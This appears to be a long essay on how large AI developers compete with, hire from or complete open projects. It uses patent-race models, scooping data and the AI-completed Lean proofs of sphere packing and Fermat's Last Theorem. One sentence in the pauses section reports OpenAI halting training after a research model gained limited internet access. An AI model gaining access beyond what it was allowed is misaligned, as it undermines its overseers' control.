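Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made that comparison in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, an incumbent that dominates the market competes with an entrant for a patent, and whichever is willing to spend more on research gets it.

Say the incumbent earns 100 if it wins the patent. If the entrant wins, the two compete for customers, and the incumbent earns 40 and the entrant 30. Losing would cost the incumbent 60, so it will bid up to 60. The entrant gets either 30 or nothing, so it will bid up to 30. The incumbent therefore wins by spending slightly more than 30. It will always outbid the entrant if

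*M* > *I* + *E*,

where *M* is the monopoly profit and *I* and *E* are what the incumbent and the entrant earn when they compete. This is usually true, because competitors cut prices to take customers from each other.

According to *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Gilbert and Newbery argue that a monopolist who is inefficient at research and development can still have a reason to outspend more efficient rivals. In the example, the incumbent could be willing to pay for a result even if it needed almost twice as much money as the entrant to get it.

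In this model the higher bidder is certain to win, but in real research outspending a rival never guarantees success. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) allows for uncertainty and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and gets the patent less than half the time.

The incumbent gains less than the entrant from succeeding early, because it keeps selling its old product until somebody succeeds, and its own research may bring that date forward. Suppose success today would be worth 100 to either firm, and the chance of succeeding later is worth 30 to either. The incumbent also expects to earn 20 from its old product while the race continues. Succeeding today instead of later would then gain the entrant 70 (100 minus 30), but the incumbent only 50 (100 minus 30 and 20). This applies mainly to inventions that replace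 the old product almost completely. If both firms would go on selling afterwards, the incumbent has a reason to pay to keep its rival out.

In these models, the incumbent has more to lose than the entrant but no more chips or researchers. A real company with ten times the staff of a small project could be less eager to win and still be more likely to win. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, found that the effect Arrow described disappears when anyone can enter the race, and that the incumbent then has more reason to invest than any outsider. If it spends less, others spend more, so holding back doesn't prolong the old product's life. A large AI developer that ignores a promising open project therefore has to expect another developer to act on it.

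A company that starts late might still give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes races in which a follower drops out unless it can hope to become the favourite, even if it is almost as likely to win as the leader. Any company that can read an open project's code has that hope. The project's members may give up instead, once a company with far more hardware has caught up with them.

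### When the rival gives the result away

The entrant in these models wants to make money. A small open project plans to let everyone use its result for free, which could make a company more eager to stop it. If the project succeeds, anyone can sell products based on its work, and the incumbent might earn 10 instead of 40. The incumbent would then pay up to 90 to prevent this, while the project has no commercial reason to bid.

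But the incumbent earns 100 only if winning stops the project from releasing its own version. A patent could do that, though the project's publications may prevent the company from getting one, because an invention must be new to be patented. If the company merely finishes first, the project can still release its version.

In the earlier example, the company finishes after 10 months and the project after 12. If the 100 and the 10 are yearly profits, the two-month lead is worth (100 − 10) × 2/12 = 15. If it costs the company 20 to catch up and finish, it should wait and download the result. A six-month lead would be worth 45, which would justify the attempt. A two-month lead would also justify it if the customers gained in those two months stayed for years.

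Waiting also lets the company find out whether the design works before spending anything on it. Some companies would want the project to succeed. A company that rents out computers gains from free software that needs a lot of computing, and might lend the project hardware to speed it up.

A company that wants credit for a breakthrough can't wait for a smaller project to finish it. OpenAI couldn't sell the Navier–Stokes proof itself. The proof was useful because it showed what OpenAI's model could do, and a second proof of the same theorem would have shown much less.

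### What second place costs

Scooping means publishing a result before another group that was already working on it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much scientists lose by being scooped in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to an archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden until about the day the paper appears, usually two to six months after the upload.

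Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams had each uploaded the same structure before the other's became public. The team whose structure became public first was the winner. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects in the archive. Because both teams had finished the work, the comparison shows the effect of coming second rather than of being a weaker team. Stronger teams might still have won more often, but Hill and Stein found the outcomes highly unpredictable and adjusted for the differences they could observe.

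Scooped scientists were 2.6% less likely to publish their work and nearly 20% less likely to get it into a top-ten journal. Their papers received 21% fewer citations, but still got 44% of the two papers' combined total. Most of the citation gap came from publishing in a lesser journal, and between papers in the same journal it was only 4%. The effect on careers lasted longer, as scooped scientists received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and scooped novices 34% fewer.

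A small open project that loses to a company during the final step is worse off than one that has already finished. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had done their first experiments but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from experiment to upload than teams that were scooped later, but their work still had value. They tended to add more structures and to write more about what the protein does, and they were more likely to use the winner's structure to help solve their own.

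Scientists expect scooping to be both more common and more costly than it is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the risks and compared the answers with the archive:

| | Scientists' estimate | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by the scooped paper | 59% | 21% |

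A small project whose members share this pessimism might hide its work to avoid a fairly small loss, or abandon it as soon as a company shows interest.

Reputation affected a laboratory's share of citations more than winning did. When a well-known laboratory beat an unknown one, it got 65% of their combined citations. When it lost, it still got 54%. If AI is similar, a famous company that comes second to an unknown project may still receive most of the attention, which gives it less reason to race.

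But AI companies care more about headlines and customers than citations, and finishing second probably earns less of both. Hill and Stein also point out that repeating an experiment has some value. A second proof of a theorem adds little unless it explains the theorem better, so a scooped paper may do better in biology than in pure mathematics.

Racing affects the quality of the work as well as who gets credit for it. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races to determine protein structures uploaded their results two months faster than scientists working on less sought-after proteins, but that those results were of significantly lower quality.

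### Hiring the people who know how

In Gilbert and Newbery's example, both sides would gain more from a takeover than from competing, because the entrant would accept anything over 30 for its patent and the incumbent would pay anything under 60. An open project has no patent to sell. Once its code is public under a free licence, the company can already use it, and if the company took over the project, the project's contributors could continue from the same code under another name.

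Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. He also noted that information spreads when staff move between firms. An open project gives away its information, but a company may still want the people who know which parts of the design work and what they have already tried.

Hiring the small project's team would be cheap for a large developer. Goertzel's 2010 plan for OpenCog included $4.3 million a year in salaries for the whole team, so a company could have offered to double everyone's pay for $8.6 million a year. Some might have refused, since people who join an open project often care about keeping the result out of a company's hands.

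Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and others at Carnegie Mellon University built a chess computer called Deep Thought, which beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen at a tournament in 1988. IBM hired Hsu and Campbell the next year, and they continued the work there. Their new machine, Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997.

The final step took eight years, even with IBM's money and with Hsu and Campbell, two of the people who knew most about the problem. Without them, IBM would probably have needed longer. Deep Thought was a university project rather than an open one in the modern sense. One could say that IBM completed the university's breakthrough, or that Hsu and Campbell completed their own with IBM's money.

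OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the open-source agent software OpenClaw, after OpenClaw had become a success. He announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, where he was to work on personal agents, which handle everyday tasks for their users. OpenClaw was to move to a foundation and remain open source, with OpenAI's support. Fortune reports that OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, and that they compete with Meta's agent, Muse.

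People had been running OpenClaw for months before Dots appeared. After OpenClaw showed that the idea was popular, OpenAI hired its founder, Steinberger, and released Dots as a commercial product about seven months later. It is unclear how much Steinberger contributed to Dots. For a company that wants customers rather than credit, this approach is safer than racing, and it works even if the company notices the project too late to finish first.

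If the project is still unfinished, hiring its best programmer also slows it down, which gives the company more time.

### A promise to stop competing

A company could also help the project finish. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The stated reason was to prevent a race late in AGI's development that left no time for safety precautions.

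OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Even a valuable proof, new architecture or popular agent wouldn't qualify.

A small open project would have trouble meeting these conditions. OpenAI would have to believe that the project was more likely than not to succeed within two years, and funders have rarely had anything near that confidence in OpenCog. The Charter mentions no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether the project was close enough and shared its values. Openness might even count against the project. In the Charter, OpenAI expects to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and it could regard a group that posts its AGI code online as careless.

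The promise would also become harder to keep as the project became more convincing. OpenAI has no obligation to the project at a 10% chance of success, but it is supposed to give up the race at 51%, when its investors and staff have the strongest reasons to want it to continue.

There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list published in April 2026, doesn't include it. Altman does expect that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman didn't explicitly say that the promise had lapsed, but a project would be unwise to rely on it.

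OpenAI and Anthropic both talk about safety, but they are also intense rivals. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that without their rivalry the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly. They have also looked for ways to cooperate. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes a plan for each to test the other's models. This is useful for safety, but it is a much smaller commitment than stopping work to help the other finish.

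### Pauses and limits

Large developers held back in 2026, though not for the sake of small projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage.

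In the example where the company finishes after 10 months and the project after 12, a six-week delay would move the company's finish to month 11½, so it would still win. The delay matters only if the final step needs the next model, since Anthropic can keep using its current models. A commenter on the LessWrong post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That could slow Anthropic more in a race with a small project, because it would have fewer people to assign.

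Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new model for its own capabilities research. This could leave a small project worse off, because after two weeks the company can work with a model that the project can't buy access to.

OpenAI's pauses were shorter. It announced a two-week pause of some training in August 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another, from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. A company can be cautious about training new models and still race to use the ones it has. The attempt on Navier–Stokes came about two weeks after the August announcement and finished about two weeks before the September pause.

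Both companies have proposed limits for the whole industry. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Such limits could give a small project more time if making the same breakthrough would cause a large developer to exceed them, but they would not help a team working on a theorem that a permitted model can already prove.

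Critics doubt that the voluntary steps slow anyone much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but reports an estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. A company that reasons this way will also be reluctant to let an open project finish, because those states could download the result.

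Companies that agree to hold back also take a legal risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under US antitrust law, alleging that they agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had already asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). A company runs much less antitrust risk if it decides independently to leave a project alone than if it agrees to do so with competitors.

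### The cost to a company's reputation

A company that wins the race may anger the people whose work it completes. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is a means to understanding, and a mass of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground".

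They also objected that companies announce results in such haste that there is no time to write a proof up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. The letter doesn't name OpenAI, but these complaints closely match the dispute over Navier–Stokes. The complaints also fit Hill and Stein's finding that people who race do worse work.

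The letter had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Terence Tao was among the first 25 signatories. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. Other mathematicians founded an Association for Human Mathematics the same week, though they had begun planning it before the proof.

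Not everybody agreed with the letter. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, accepted that mathematics was in crisis but thought the letter treated one attitude to the subject as the right one. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, care most about solving problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections would "not age well", because ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agreed with the criticism of the companies but argued that mathematicians had not nurtured students and ideas with great care either. Pachter also found it ironic that the signatories complained of haste but said they had been too rushed to consult more widely.

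The letter's signatories ask companies to address the problem but don't call for a boycott or threaten any other penalty. Their main leverage is that AI-made ideas need willing mathematicians to explain them and connect them to the rest of the subject. A company needs that help if it wants its proofs to be understood, but needs it less if it mainly wants to show investors what its model can do. Companies kept working on famous problems that autumn.

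Bad publicity may not be enough to stop an attempt that costs *C* and is worth *V* if it succeeds. If success also does *R* worth of damage to the company's reputation, the chance of success that the company needs rises from *C*/*V* to

*C* / (*V* − *R*).

In the earlier example, where an attempt costs $5 million and success is worth $100 million, $50 million of lost goodwill raises the chance of success the company needs from 5% to 10%. The loss has to reach $90 million before the company needs a 50% chance. When an attempt costs this little compared with the value of success, a company will leave the problem alone only if it expects to lose goodwill worth almost as much as the breakthrough.

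A company can also reduce *R* and stay in the race by offering the smaller group a share of the credit. OpenAI's talks with Buckmaster about authorship made matters worse. Math, Inc. had more success with the sphere-packing team, and the two made a joint announcement.

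## Companies that completed open formal-proof projects

Math, Inc. and the sphere-packing team jointly announced a formalization, a proof rewritten so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had started the project and worked on it in public, and the company's AI system finished it. Later in 2026, Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which another open team was working on. These two cases fit the scenario better than Navier–Stokes does because both open teams had published their code and plans and had given a rough idea of how long they expected to take.

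### Blueprints, gaps and a shared library

A proof written for people skips steps that an expert can fill in. In the proof checker Lean, a formalizer has to write out every step, even trivial ones, so that each follows from the axioms or from a result Lean has already checked.

A project usually starts with a blueprint, a document that breaks the proof into definitions and intermediate results, called lemmas, and shows which depend on which. Contributors choose a lemma, state it in Lean and try to prove it. Where a proof is missing, they write "sorry", and Lean accepts the statement for the time being. For example, one person can state that the sum of two even numbers is even, leave a sorry where the proof belongs, and let others use the statement immediately. The main theorem is finished when nothing it depends on contains a sorry.

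Anyone who downloads a public project can count its sorrys, so a company can learn much more about the remaining work than it could have learned from OpenCog's code. However, the count doesn't show whether a gap will take an hour or several months to fill.

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the intended mathematics. People still have to check the definitions and main statements.

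Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a free library of formalized mathematics. More than 600 people have contributed to it since 2017, and it now has over two million lines. Definitions can be harder to get right than proofs. Buzzard (2026), the mathematician who leads the open Fermat project, said in the talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that Mathlib's definition of a Riemannian manifold, a curved space in which one can measure lengths and angles, took many months of thought, experiment and review. Besides proving their main theorem, projects often try to move their own definitions and lemmas into Mathlib, where reviewers want general, readable code that others can reuse.

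### The prime number theorem

Math, Inc. announced its first large formalization, a proof of the strong prime number theorem, in September 2025, soon after the company started. The prime number theorem gives an estimate of how many primes there are below any large number, and the strong version puts a tighter limit on the error. Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao led an open project on the theorem and related results. Math, Inc.'s system, Gauss, produced its proof in about three weeks, compared with about 18 months for the open project.

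Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said on the Lean community's online forum that Gauss had written four of the main files from scratch and that the company had adapted three others from the open project (Poiroux 2025, *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*). People wrote the blueprint. When Gauss got stuck, they rewrote the relevant part or added intermediate steps, so the three weeks included a good deal of work by mathematicians.

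Jason Rute, another participant in the discussion, thought the comparison with 18 months was misleading, because many people had joined the open project to learn Lean. He added that if a company finishes the theorem, these learners have to find another project, and a company may finish that one too. Math, Inc. had at least told Kontorovich and Tao about its result some weeks before the announcement.

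Rute asked Kevin Buzzard, the leader of the Fermat project, whether he would be happy or sad if Math, Inc. scooped him. Buzzard answered, "I would be elated!" Neither man expected this to happen soon. Gauss's proof used only about 30 definitions, all basic, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem needs many difficult ones.

### Sphere packing

The sphere-packing problem is to find how much of a space identical balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that no arrangement in eight dimensions is denser than E8, in which the balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

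Her proof relies on an earlier theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Take a smooth function *f* that dies away quickly far from the origin and is never positive at a distance of 1 or more. Its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves, must never be negative. Then no packing can have a density greater than

*f*(0) / *f̂*(0) × *V*,

where *V* is the volume of a ball of radius ½. In eight dimensions *V* is π⁴/6144, so a suitable function with *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) = 16 proves that E8 is the best packing. Viazovska constructed such a "magic" function from modular forms, which are functions with an unusual amount of symmetry.

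Viazovska began formalizing the proof in early 2024 with Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate who wanted to learn the mathematics from the person who had discovered it. She wrote the first blueprint. Other mathematicians and students joined, including specialists in modular forms. The code stayed private for more than a year, at first because the project wasn't ready for outside contributors and later to protect Hariharan's master's thesis. The team published it on 13 June 2025, according to *The Sphere Packing Project*, a Lean community history written by the project's maintainers.

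Two companies contacted the team that autumn. Harmonic let the team use its AI system, Aristotle, and members of the project submitted several of the resulting proofs. Math, Inc. reported that its AI system, Gauss, had filled 30 sorrys (placeholders for missing proofs), including a version of an integral that the team had struggled with for months. Math, Inc. contributed some of these proofs to the project, then stopped writing to the team, which assumed that the company had lost interest.

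The maintainers kept looking for help from AI companies. They planned a public challenge in which several companies' systems would attempt parts of the proof, but postponed it because only one company was interested and able to take part. At a conference in Bologna in December, Hariharan and Viazovska openly invited AI companies to get involved.

On 29 January 2026, Math, Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, emailed Hariharan to suggest meeting the next day. When they met, Han asked for help with the 24-dimensional version of the problem. Hariharan thought they should finish dimension 8 first, but Han told him Gauss already had. While the maintainers were checking the dimension 8 code, Gauss also finished dimension 24. The team and the company then agreed to announce the results together.

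Poiroux gave Math, Inc.'s side in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. He said the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It then used dimension 8 as a test, and he said the finished proof "totally surprised us". He accepted that outsiders might think the company had deliberately kept its progress secret. Hariharan's team had planned to leave part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis.

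The maintainers estimated that dimension 8 would have taken them six more months with existing tools, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*. If those months ran from the end of January, *T* was about 13½ months, counting from the public release in June. Math, Inc. finished after seven and a half months, although it did not exist when the code came out and spent more than two months out of contact while it improved Gauss. The remaining proof then took five days. Since the company had about six months to spare, it could have noticed the project in the spring and still finished before the maintainers.

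### What people and Gauss contributed

Before those five days, the project had about 20,000 lines of code. Its members had defined packings, density and E8, stated the main theorem and the conditions on the magic function, and formalized much of the theory of modular forms that the proof needs. One member, Seewoo Lee, had also found a more algebraic proof of the final inequalities, which looked easier to formalize than Viazovska's.

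One of the largest gaps concerned the two functions, *a* and *b*, that make up the magic function. The proof requires that a Fourier transform leave *a* unchanged and reverse the sign of *b*. Both functions are sums of integrals along paths in the complex plane, and the argument replaces some of these paths with others that give the same value. The team had formalized this replacement for rectangular paths but had not managed it for paths that touch the edge of the region where the functions are defined. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss completed this part.

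Gauss brought the code to about 80,000 lines, and a later clean-up reduced it to 60,000. Three-quarters of the 80,000 lines were new, but this exaggerates Gauss's share of the work because it often repeated itself, proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2, and reproved results already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues also stress that Gauss worked directly from the human-written blueprint and code. In this case a company completed what an open project had begun, and the project's careful planning had made the final step easier for someone else to take.

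The dimension 24 proof is a test of how much that planning mattered. Math, Inc. says it gave Gauss only the original paper, and the proof took two weeks, compared with five days for dimension 8. Math, Inc. had its work on dimension 8 to build on, since the mathematics is closely related, but it could probably have formalized dimension 8 without the blueprint too, only more slowly. If the maintainers had kept their work private, Math, Inc. would still have finished first, though by a smaller margin, and the project would have had fewer contributors.

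### Fermat's Last Theorem in spring 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and wrote part of it with Richard Taylor. Their papers are about 150 pages long, but they rely on a lot of earlier work, and Buzzard estimates that the full proof is 2,000 to 3,000 pages.

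Buzzard had a £1 million British research grant to work on the formalization from October 2024 to September 2029. He aimed to reduce the theorem to results mathematicians already knew in the 1980s and to assume those results for the time being, so he had not promised a complete proof. He chose a more modern proof than Wiles's because he wanted Lean to have the tools that number theorists use today.

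Buzzard described his progress in a talk on 8 April 2026. He and his colleagues had spent most of 2025 proving that a certain space of automorphic forms, objects central to modern number theory, is finite-dimensional. He could have assumed this result, which had been known since the 1960s, but proving it would bring important definitions into Mathlib. In 2026 he had written out by hand the reduction to results known in the 1980s, except for one major theorem he planned to cover in later lectures. He hoped to have a good blueprint by the end of the year.

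He was confident of reaching his goal by 2029 but could not see how anyone would formalize the whole theorem by then. He argued that companies chose their targets carefully and had so far succeeded with proofs whose definitions were simple or already in Mathlib. When he had asked an AI for one of the definitions he needed, its first two attempts were wrong, though the second was closer, and its third was nearly right.

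He set companies two challenges. One was to define a family of geometric spaces that every known proof of the theorem uses. The other was to formalize Mazur's theorem, a 1970s result with a 150-page proof, about elliptic curves. He also joked that he might spend the grant on a cruise round the world, come back in 2028 and let AI formalize all of Fermat's Last Theorem in a week.

### Eleven days in August

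Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and leads a research group at Columbia University, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. The first attempts failed. The agents got some results, then lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. Only about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the finished proof came from these attempts.

The successful run used Prove2Me, an open formalization platform that Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia and elsewhere. People or agents usually fill sorrys by editing a shared set of files. Chen and colleagues explain that this works badly with many agents, because their edits interfere with each other and a change to one lemma can force Lean to recheck everything that depends on it.

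On Prove2Me, each theorem has its own entry with a fixed statement. Agents submit proofs separately, so they can work on different theorems, or on the same one, without editing each other's files. If a theorem is too hard to prove directly, an agent can prove it by assuming several easier statements. Those statements become new entries that other agents can try to prove. Once all of them have proofs, the platform marks the original theorem as proved. Agents can also search plain-language descriptions to find results they can reuse.

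The platform lets many agents work on a large proof at once. For example, if a theorem depends on ten statements and each of those depends on ten more, a hundred agents can work on the lowest level simultaneously. No agent has to keep track of the whole argument, because the platform records how the parts fit together.

DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind Prove2Me, credits the platform with making the proof possible. The laboratory has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic also reports that the effort succeeded after the switch to Prove2Me. The successful run used new tools for coordinating the agents as well, so the platform may not be the only reason it succeeded.

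Dozens of agents started on 7 August 2026 and finished on 17 August. According to Anthropic, they proved 29,500 of the theorems used in the final proof and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib contains. They used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion output tokens (short pieces of text). The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally told the agents what to do first.

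On the fifth day, four months after Buzzard's challenge, the agents proved the part of Mazur's theorem that they needed. That morning they had still estimated in their shared plan that the remaining work would take one to three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. They had also expected a later step to take weeks, and it took a little over two hours. If the agents doing the work could be this wrong about how much was left, a company watching from outside would have little chance of estimating it well.

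Errors were common. Agents normally checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before anyone had used the lemma in a proof. Lean would have rejected a false proof anyway, but checking early saved the agents from spending hours on statements nobody could prove.

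### What Anthropic took from open projects

Anthropic's agents followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument instead of Buzzard's route. They proved everything down to Lean's axioms, including the older results that Buzzard intended to assume.

The proof's opening steps follow the blueprint of Buzzard's open project, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier one called flt-regular. These make up less than 0.2% of the complete proof's 60,474 files, although a file that sets up a difficult idea can be worth hundreds of routine ones. The main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, but flt-regular already included a formal proof of the theorem for a class of primes that includes 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

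Mathlib was a larger contribution. Volunteers had spent more than eight years on the definitions and lemmas that both projects use, and they gave the result away. Without it, Anthropic would have had to formalize much more ordinary mathematics first, so comparing 11 days with Buzzard's five years leaves out a lot of the volunteers' work.

"Completed" is therefore less accurate for Fermat than for sphere packing. Anthropic used a different proof to reach the theorem in the open project's title, and would probably have reached it without the project's own files. The project was also not close to finishing, since it was about three years from its planned partial result and had no date for a full proof. Anthropic could have waited until 2029 to start and still finished first. In the timing condition, *n* hardly mattered, because *f* had fallen from longer than anyone could predict to 11 days.

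Prove2Me is a less clear case of a company overtaking an open project by its own means. One company's agents produced its best-known result, but other people can use the platform too. Chen and colleagues designed it so that members of the public could pool their agents, because they objected that earlier large formalizations had depended on one organisation's private computing. By September it had 186 open projects, called missions. In a small experiment, Anthropic researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions used Prove2Me to formalize a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, which took only three days.

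### Buzzard's response

Anthropic emailed Buzzard after finishing the proof but before publishing it. He was at a music festival in Wales with almost no phone reception, and he assumed the sender was a crank. He realized his mistake a week later while going through nearly 1,000 unread emails.

He then compiled the code and ran a standard tool to confirm that it proves the right theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* adds that he looked for signs of cheating. An agent picked out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he inspected those roughly 100 lines. He concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely.

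On 4 September, Kevin Buzzard wrote on his blog, Xena, that Anthropic had beaten him to formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem with the result in *FLT* (2026). He congratulated the company and was excited about what the result meant for formalization. He thought it had taught mathematicians essentially nothing about the theorem itself, because he had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was correct. But if AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it can soon check new research as people write it, and find arguments that rely on results nobody has properly proved.

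He also said he still had work to do. His grant commits him to adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to making a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He doubted that Anthropic would make such a document.

Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. The Next Web multiplied six billion output tokens by $50 per million, the list price of Fable 5.1, and got $300,000. This figure is only illustrative, because Anthropic presumably ran its own model for less than it charges customers, and the calculation leaves out failed attempts, staff and the text the agents read. An outsider with a comparable model and the right tools might have paid a few hundred thousand dollars for the output, which a well-funded academic project could afford but most volunteers could not.

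### What the companies left undone

Both companies produced proofs that Lean accepts, but neither produced the kind of code the open projects wanted. The sphere-packing team had set out to write code that was readable, maintainable and useful for later work. It found that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up. After the announcement, the maintainers were still working on the cleanup with Math, Inc. and had asked volunteers to help.

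The Fermat code is much further from that standard. Anthropic published an assessment that Claude wrote about two weeks after the run. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When the team moved the proof to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Compiling everything takes almost six hours on a 96-core computer.

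Many of the results are also too narrow for general use, because Anthropic's agents often proved only the case that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared parts of the code with the original papers and found some results that apply only to Frey curves, the special curves that a counterexample to the theorem would produce. He found no mathematical error, but a number theorist who needs the general version of such a result still has to wait for someone to formalize it.

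| | Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| How close the open project was | About six months, by its own estimate | About three years from a partial result, with no date for a full proof |
| What the company reused | The blueprint, the definitions and about 20,000 lines of code | Mathlib, the opening steps of the blueprint and 106 adapted files |
| Notice to the project | Contact in autumn 2025, then more than two months of silence | An email after the proof was finished |
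| Time for the successful run | 5 days | 11 days |
| Cost | Not given in the announcement | Not announced; about $300,000 for output tokens at list price |
| Left undone | Cleaning up the code and merging it into the project | Readable code, general theorems, additions to Mathlib and the modern proof |

Companies may never take up the unfinished work, because a better definition of an automorphic form does not make headlines the way a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does. A company also cannot simply hand its code to Mathlib. In September 2026, the library had around 3,000 open contributions, more than 600 of them in the active review queue, according to The Next Web. Its reviewers were reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of it was poor. An open project can therefore still have several years of useful work left after a company proves the theorem first, though that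 work may be harder to fund.

### A known destination

The companies started from proofs that Viazovska and Wiles had already found and other mathematicians had checked. The companies' systems had to translate these proofs into Lean and fill in the steps that people leave out. This is difficult, but it divides into thousands of small tasks, and Lean can check each one without human help. A small project close to building a new kind of AI may have no such list of tasks, and its members may not know whether their approach works.

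Math, Inc. was also a poor example of a large developer, because it was a start-up with a very small team, though it had support from DARPA, the American military's research agency. The open project had a Fields Medal winner and several specialists in the relevant mathematics. Math, Inc.'s advantage was its AI system, Gauss, so the sphere-packing case is better evidence that a strong AI system can finish a well-planned project than that a big organisation can. Anthropic is large, but only a small team there worked on Fermat.

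The open teams had little reason to race. The sphere-packing maintainers had asked companies for help, and Buzzard had said he would be delighted to lose. A team that expected fame or money from the final result might have hurried, or kept its last steps private.

Companies also chose these cases and announced them because they had succeeded. Buzzard warned in April that companies pick impressive targets on which their systems are likely to work. Nobody knows how many other formalizations they tried and abandoned. Harmonic had access to the same sphere-packing project as Math, Inc., and its system contributed proofs but did not finish the theorem.

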